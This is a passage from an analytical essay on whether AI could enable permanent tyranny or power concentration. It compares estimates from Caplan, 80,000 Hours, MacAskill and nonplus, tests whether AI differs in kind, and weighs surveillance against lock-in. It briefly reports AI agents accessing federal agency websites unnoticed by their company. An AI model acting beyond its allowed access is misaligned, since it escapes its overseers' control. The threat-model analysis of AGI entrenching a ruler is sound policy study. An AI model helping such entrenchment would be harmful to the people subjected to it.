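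In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) doubts that a company would get this far. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its owners intend, nonplus estimates a combined chance of about 8% that routes involving only the leader of an AI company leave a tiny group in control of the future. The estimate is low mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

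Events in 2026 give mixed support to this view. The US government punished Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot" about concentrated power. But in September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding", and President Trump signed it too. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment makes the companies' own boards responsible for audits, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Shortly before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed the websites of two federal agencies months earlier without the company noticing. A government has the means to stop a company, but it might not see the danger in time, or might not want to act.

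If the government did act, it might take the company's AI for itself. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries about how much control the executive would gain. In nonplus's estimate, more than half of the risk comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. The most likely of these are a dictatorship pulling ahead of the democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with one of the top AI companies. A government's power over its companies, though good protection against an ambitious chief executive, would not protect against an ambitious president.

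Cotra is interested in two rules that might restrain both. A company would have to sell any model it used internally and train its models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone independent would have to check that companies complied. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies at the same level, because a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

### A world government by agreement

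Countries might also give up their independence voluntarily, for instance to prevent a catastrophe. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan asks people who want this to consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He puts the chance of a long-lasting totalitarian world government at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number doesn't fall during the next thousand years.

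This route would end in permanent tyranny only if governments signed a treaty and surrendered their armed forces, no country could leave, and a tyrant captured the new institution. The first condition is a serious obstacle, because powerful countries have rarely accepted an authority they could not block. Five countries can each veto any substantive decision of the United Nations Security Council, and the UN has no army of its own. A frightening enough accident with AI might change governments' minds, but they could still limit what they gave up. For example, they could create an agency that only inspected data centres, which would be much less useful to a tyrant than one that commanded the world's soldiers.

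In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how two countries could enforce a treaty without a world government by building all their military and police AI to uphold it. Each would have to verify that the other's systems really had this aim, which would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work than anyone has now. Each would also have to be sure that the other had no secret army.

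Such treaties could prevent wars, but rulers could also use them against their subjects. In 1815 the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia promised to help one another, and in 1849 Russian troops crushed a Hungarian revolt against Austria. Five years later Austria allied with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War. If AI systems had enforced the promise, Austria could not have changed sides.

### A lasting balance of power

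A regime would not need to eliminate its rivals to last permanently if they could never defeat it. Scholars of international relations use "defence-dominance" for conditions in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If these conditions never ended, each bloc could keep its own order for ever, whether good or bad. Nuclear deterrence, the main obstacle to world conquest, would make this outcome more likely.

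Defence has had the advantage before, but only temporarily. Castles protected their owners until attackers had good enough cannon, and tanks helped to end the stalemate of trench warfare. For a permanent balance, defence would have to keep its advantage until there was nothing important left to invent. MacAskill thinks this is most plausible between star systems. An attacker would have to send weapons across light years of space, while the defender could draw on the energy of an entire star. But a projectile travelling at close to the speed of light would give almost no warning, so the defender would be far from certain to win.

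If stars are easy to defend, the people who claim them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill says the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it. These craft could carry AI and robots that would build industry on arrival. The distribution of power when settlement begins might therefore matter far more than anything that happens later.

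A balance of power would make global tyranny less likely, but it would raise the chance that some part of the world falls under tyranny. Suppose there are five equally large blocs, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance that at least one does is about 67%, and the chance that all five do is 0.03%. If a single government ruled everyone and had the same 20% chance, the chance of tyranny everywhere would be 20%. The expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 20% in both cases. One tyrannical bloc out of five would be a terrible and perhaps endless harm to its people, but it would not destroy most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

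The free blocs might still change the tyrannical one without invading it if its leaders envied life elsewhere, as Caplan thinks the leaders of earlier tyrannies did. Such envy would be a weak threat to a regime run by AI systems with no interest in living better, but a stronger one if people still held the important posts.

### Aliens and the end of resources

Even a world government might eventually face the alien competitors that Robin Hanson expects. They could overthrow a tyranny or replace it with something worse. But if stars are easy to defend, the tyrant could hold out against aliens as well as people.

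A regime that stayed on Earth would end when the planet's complex life did, but one that spread to other stars could get energy from the smallest of them for trillions of years. Even if aliens or the end of the Sun eventually ended the regime, that would not help the people who had lived under it before then.

### Four estimates of different events

There are at least four published numbers for how likely or how large such a change is. They range from 0.3% to about a third, but they measure different things.

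| Source | What the number measures | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government arises and lasts at least 1,000 years | Arises within 1,000 years of 2008 | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Somebody gains a decisive advantage over all rivals and entrenches their rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| MacAskill | How much the variance in the future's value will fall | This century | About a third |
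| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future | If superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | About 23% |

Caplan says that his 5% involves "guesswork" and does not calculate it. His estimate depends on politics and on technologies other than AI. If genetic screening for personality became cheap, he would lower the estimate to 3% if parents were free to choose and raise it to 10% if governments regulated the screening extensively. AI was one of the dangers in the book that did not frighten him, and he wrote in his Econlib post that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario either.

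80,000 Hours estimates the risk of entrenchment at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology will make it possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5% chance that they will succeed. The reasoning is easy to check, but the result is very sensitive to the guesses. Raising the first guess to 90% would give 1.1%, and doubling all three would give 2.5%.

Caplan's 5% is closer to the 0.3% than it looks, because it covers a period ten times as long. If the risk were the same in every century, 5% over 1,000 years would be about 0.5% per century. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since Caplan considered only a world government, while 80,000 Hours also worries about a dictator who permanently entrenches himself in one large country.

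MacAskill's figure is an expected reduction in variance, not a probability. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The average is 50 and every outcome is 50 away from it, so the variance is 50², or 2,500. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that some event this century would settle the outcome for good, and otherwise nothing changed. The chance of being locked into the worthless future would then be one in six. But the variance would also fall by a third if nothing were settled and the odds shifted from 50:50 to about 79:21, in either direction.

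Variance can also fall because good outcomes become more secure. MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people, such as people creating institutions enforced by AGI or settling space. He argues at length that such events are fairly likely, but the fraction is his own judgement.

The 23% comes partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. nonplus gives wide ranges around the results. The figure leaves out the chance that superintelligence never arrives or that nobody can control it. It includes rulers who might govern well, although MacAskill thinks people who become world dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

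If the two conditions have a 50% chance of both holding, and one such group in five would rule as permanent tyrants, the risk of permanent tyranny is 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.3%. That is still more than seven times the figure from 80,000 Hours, though the 50% and the one in five are invented. The remaining gap probably reflects a real disagreement about whether other people would stop an attempt. 80,000 Hours gives an attempt only a 5% chance of success, even if the technology exists.

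In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give a probability of at least 20% that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. This is different from the probability that lock-in will happen, because someone could be certain that such stability is possible and still think nobody would ever bring it about.

Averaging these estimates or treating them as independent would be a mistake. 80,000 Hours relies on *AGI and Lock-in* for its view of what is feasible, and MacAskill helped found the organisation. None of the estimates is based on how often similar events have happened, because there have been none. 80,000 Hours says its own figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the figure would be too low if people took it as a reason not to resist.

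## Difference in kind or difference in degree

Two people could agree on the chance of permanent tyranny and still disagree about whether AI makes the danger new. One might think AI gives rulers a new way to stay in power, while the other thinks it only makes surveillance cheaper and armies more obedient. They might also mean different things by "a difference in kind", which can be tested for in at least three ways.

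### Three tests

The simplest test for a difference in kind is whether a technology works by a new mechanism, but this doesn't reliably identify threats of permanent lock-in. AI passes the test because no earlier tool could carry out an order using judgement, without a person. Radio and nuclear fission also passed, and neither made a tyranny permanent. The test can also miss dangers, since a world state might last for ever using only informers and a loyal army.

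A better test of whether permanent lock-in differs in kind from a long tyranny is whether there is a threshold past which a regime's risk of falling shrinks towards zero. Nuclear chain reactions have such a threshold. If each fission triggers 0.99 more on average, one fission leads to about 100 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.01, it can keep growing. Similarly, a regime whose risk of falling stays at 5% a term will eventually fall, but one whose risk starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth every term has about a 60% chance of lasting for ever. A small change in what rulers can do could therefore turn a long tyranny into a permanent one.

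The third test is whether people can still respond once the harm has begun. They can usually flee, strike, pass laws or wait for the ruler to die. If none of this would work after a certain point, they have to act before then. Some earlier technologies left people in particular places with no effective response. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that the inventions that carried European power across the oceans did this to the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. No technology has yet done it to the subjects of a tyranny worldwide.

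The last two tests usually agree, but they give different answers when rulers have designed a population to approve of them. Such people could respond but never will. The threshold test gives the right answer here, because the regime is as permanent as one whose people cannot respond.

### The case for a difference in kind

Coups, mutinies, revolts and disloyal heirs all threaten a ruler because people can choose to act against the ruler's wishes. Terror, pay and surveillance make such choices rarer, but the ruler still depends on people who can make them. AI that did all of these people's work as the ruler intended would remove all these dangers at once.

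A ruler gains little from removing dangers one at a time, because any that remain can still end the regime. The regime can last indefinitely only once the last danger is gone. Tools for repression could therefore have improved for centuries without making any tyranny permanent, even if the next improvement would. On this view, the failure of radio, informers and nuclear weapons to make a regime permanent is only weak evidence that AI would fail to do so.

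A regime that replaced its own people with AI would still face foreign enemies, so it would also need a decisive lead over them or a lasting defence against them. AI would bring new dangers too, such as a flaw shared by every copy of a system.

### The case for a difference in degree

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, includes mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among AI's serious risks. But they think AI amplifies instabilities that societies already have, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. They also expect change to take decades. After Edison opened his first central power station, factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

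If rulers automate their states slowly, other people will have many chances to stop them. Suppose permanent rule takes ten steps, such as automating the police, the army and the power stations, and opponents have a 20% chance of blocking each one. The ruler then has about an 11% chance of completing all ten. But if completing the first three steps leaves opponents powerless, the chance rises to 51%.

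Nobody has ever observed a permanent tyranny. People who argue that one could arise infer this from what AI might do, much as James Burnham inferred in 1940 that Germany's conquests were irreversible. 80,000 Hours worries about stable totalitarianism but expects most long-lasting forms of it to end eventually.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is about speed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, producing systems capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that even self-improving AI would follow the usual slow patterns of adoption. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That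 may be so, but it doesn't make the essay false.

The speed of AI adoption matters less to permanence than this exchange suggests. Slow adoption gives opponents more time, but a regime that took a century to automate its army could last as long as one that took a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they do not know what will come after the world they describe, and their essay leaves out military AI, which is the kind a tyrant would need most. They expect slow adoption because institutions will not trust unproven systems with dangerous decisions. That reason applies less to a ruler who does not care whether the systems kill the wrong people, though he would still worry that an automated army might disobey him.

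No one has observed a permanent lock-in, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about it. But that can't settle whether lock-in could be permanent, because an observer would not know that a regime would last forever even in its five-thousandth year.

### How the four premises hold up

The premise that past tyrannies ended through a few recurring causes fits history well, though the list of causes may be incomplete. The premise that earlier technologies left at least one of these causes in place is true of every regime so far, but it is less certain for a regime without rivals, because none has existed. The last premise, that a tyranny that none of these causes can end does harm indefinitely, holds as long as the harm does not dwindle and the regime's resources last.

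The argument therefore depends mainly on its least supported premise, that AI could remove every cause of collapse. Engineers know how to keep exact copies of a digital mind for a very long time, but nobody knows how to guarantee its loyalty, keep its values fixed while it learns, or rule out a cause of collapse that no one has thought of. The premise is a plausible claim about what AGI could eventually do, but it is unproven.

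Facial recognition and similar tools that police forces use now differ from older methods only in degree, because they help officers who can still refuse orders. AGI that reliably obeyed a ruler and did all his regime's work would differ in kind by the threshold test, provided no rival could defeat it.

### Whether other technologies could lock in an order

The threshold test doesn't mention AI, so another technology might pass it. The table gives rough judgements of which dangers each technology could remove if it worked very well.

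| Technology | Foreign attack | Revolt | Disloyal soldiers and officials | Heirs who want something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance by people | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Life extension | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Genetic selection | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Brain scans, drugs or implants | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Nuclear-armed world state with a human army | Yes | No | No | Partly |
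| AGI that obeys the ruler | With a decisive lead or lasting defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Bryan Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian regimes last longer. Such regimes could already keep a country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but they could not find the secret sceptics in their own party. Caplan therefore worries more about brain scans that expose these sceptics, drugs that make citizens docile without making them much less productive, and genetic tests for party membership. The most ambitious regime would breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages.

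Such methods might keep a regime in place for a long time without AI. If each heir has a 5% chance of abandoning the founder's aims, there is only a 13% chance that none does in 1,000 years. Screening that cut the 5% to 0.5% would raise this to 82%. But over a million years the chance would still be almost zero, so the screening would have to be almost perfect. People would also have to read the scans and choose the embryos, and a sceptic among them could let other sceptics through.

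Life extension would postpone the succession problem but would not stop a rival from removing the ruler. A world state with nuclear weapons would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbour for its officials to envy, but its generals could still overthrow it. If the world state could also reliably screen everyone in power, it might remove all four dangers in the table. AGI is therefore not the only possible route to lock-in, but it is the most worrying because it could replace disloyal people without waiting for a new generation to grow up and could speed up the invention of the other technologies.

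A technology's effect also depends on who controls it. Caplan expects parents who choose their children's genes to want many different things, which would keep the population varied, whereas a government might want conformity. Because the same technologies have large benefits, he would leave such choices to individuals and watch governments closely. He thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk that the secret police will murder them in 1,000 years.

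### When prevention causes lock-in

A government might try to prevent one catastrophe with powers that make permanent tyranny more likely. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on the research would probably have failed, because other physicists would have worked out the method.

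Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual, countries cannot reliably solve their gravest shared problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

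To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom does not say that anyone should build it. He notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that it "could be game over for political progress" if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

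Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, starts from the premise that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and that people can misuse almost all of it. He argues that one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity, and that among eight billion people somebody will want to. If one person in a billion tried each year, there would be eight attempts a year. Even if the police stopped 99.9% of them, humanity would have only about a 45% chance of surviving a century.

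Huemer doubts that governments could restrict every dangerous technology or build a defence against each one. He suggests that everyone may need constant monitoring, especially government officials, and asks his readers for a better idea. One reader replied that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said the danger from individuals remained unsolved.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too much on governance. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have often exaggerated how intolerable their problems were. He also rejects Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one. He thinks any world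 government would begin democratically and that the danger is what it might become once no other country was left.

Whether surveillance is worth the risk of permanent tyranny depends on what it would prevent. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion, as devastation, but the survivors could recover, which they could not do under a permanent tyranny. The case for surveillance is stronger if it prevents extinction. Suppose it removes a 10% risk of extinction but adds a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, and the future is otherwise worth 60 on a scale where extinction is worth 0. If the tyranny is worth −20, surveillance raises the expected value from 54 to 56. If the tyranny is worth −100, surveillance lowers it to 52.

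The same problem arises if a government tries to stop dangerous AI by making its own AI dominant. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would, in theory, satisfy his hypothesis. But a tyrant who captured that superpower would face no rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor object that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power, while defending against people who misuse AI means spreading it. They prefer to make societies more resilient, for instance by having several regulators and making AI widely available for defence, though they admit that some of these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

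According to a reply to Thompson written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, restricting access to AI keeps others behind for only a few months. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, which could permanently expand its power.

Resilience consists largely of recovering from shocks, so it is less useful after lock-in than before. Before lock-in, a would-be tyrant would have to defeat many independent companies, courts and regulators instead of capturing one central authority.

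### The lock-in paradox

William MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's examples of what might help, which include protecting free speech and adopting international rules that stop any country from becoming too populous. Without such rules, MacAskill fears, the ideologies that build the strongest armies would suppress the rest.

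The paradox is not a contradiction, because a rule that elections must take place every four years leaves open who wins them. But somebody has to enforce the rule and decide what counts as breaking it. An authority that could limit every country's population, for example, could probably also impose its values. Hanson complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

One answer is to give dangerous powers an expiry date. In his post on viatopia, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause frontier development for a month and then decide whether to extend the pause. A commenter pointed out that people who fear a permanent ban might oppose even a one-month pause because they would expect extensions. An expiry date also works only if somebody independent of the ruler can refuse to renew the power. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without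 parliament, was due to expire after four years, but a parliament of Nazis renewed it twice and Hitler then extended it by decree.

MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people are safe from calamity and work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson says more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt. But the central power that protected the reflection might influence the debate or refuse to let it end. A shorter reflection in several independent countries would need less central power, but it would give less protection if one of them broke away to seize an advantage.

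Divided control is more promising, because it could provide the independent refusal that expiry dates need. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it works only if several independent parties give permission, and so that officials see only what they legitimately need. If five parties each independently have a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate use, requiring all five to agree reduces the chance of an abuse to 1 in 100,000 but blocks 23% of legitimate uses. Requiring any three to agree makes the chance of an abuse about 0.9% and blocks about 0.1% of legitimate uses. These figures no longer hold if one party gains control of the others, as a ruler who had captured the courts and parliament would.

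Even a system that its owners kept switched off would be dangerous, because a later government could turn it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. That is possible, but a government could still misuse the carefully built system in a later crisis.

Narrower measures avoid much of this danger. Bostrom suggests, for example, letting a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. This would not stop every black ball, but it would require watching only a few companies and laboratories, rather than everyone on Earth. A tyrant who took control of the inspectors would also gain very little.
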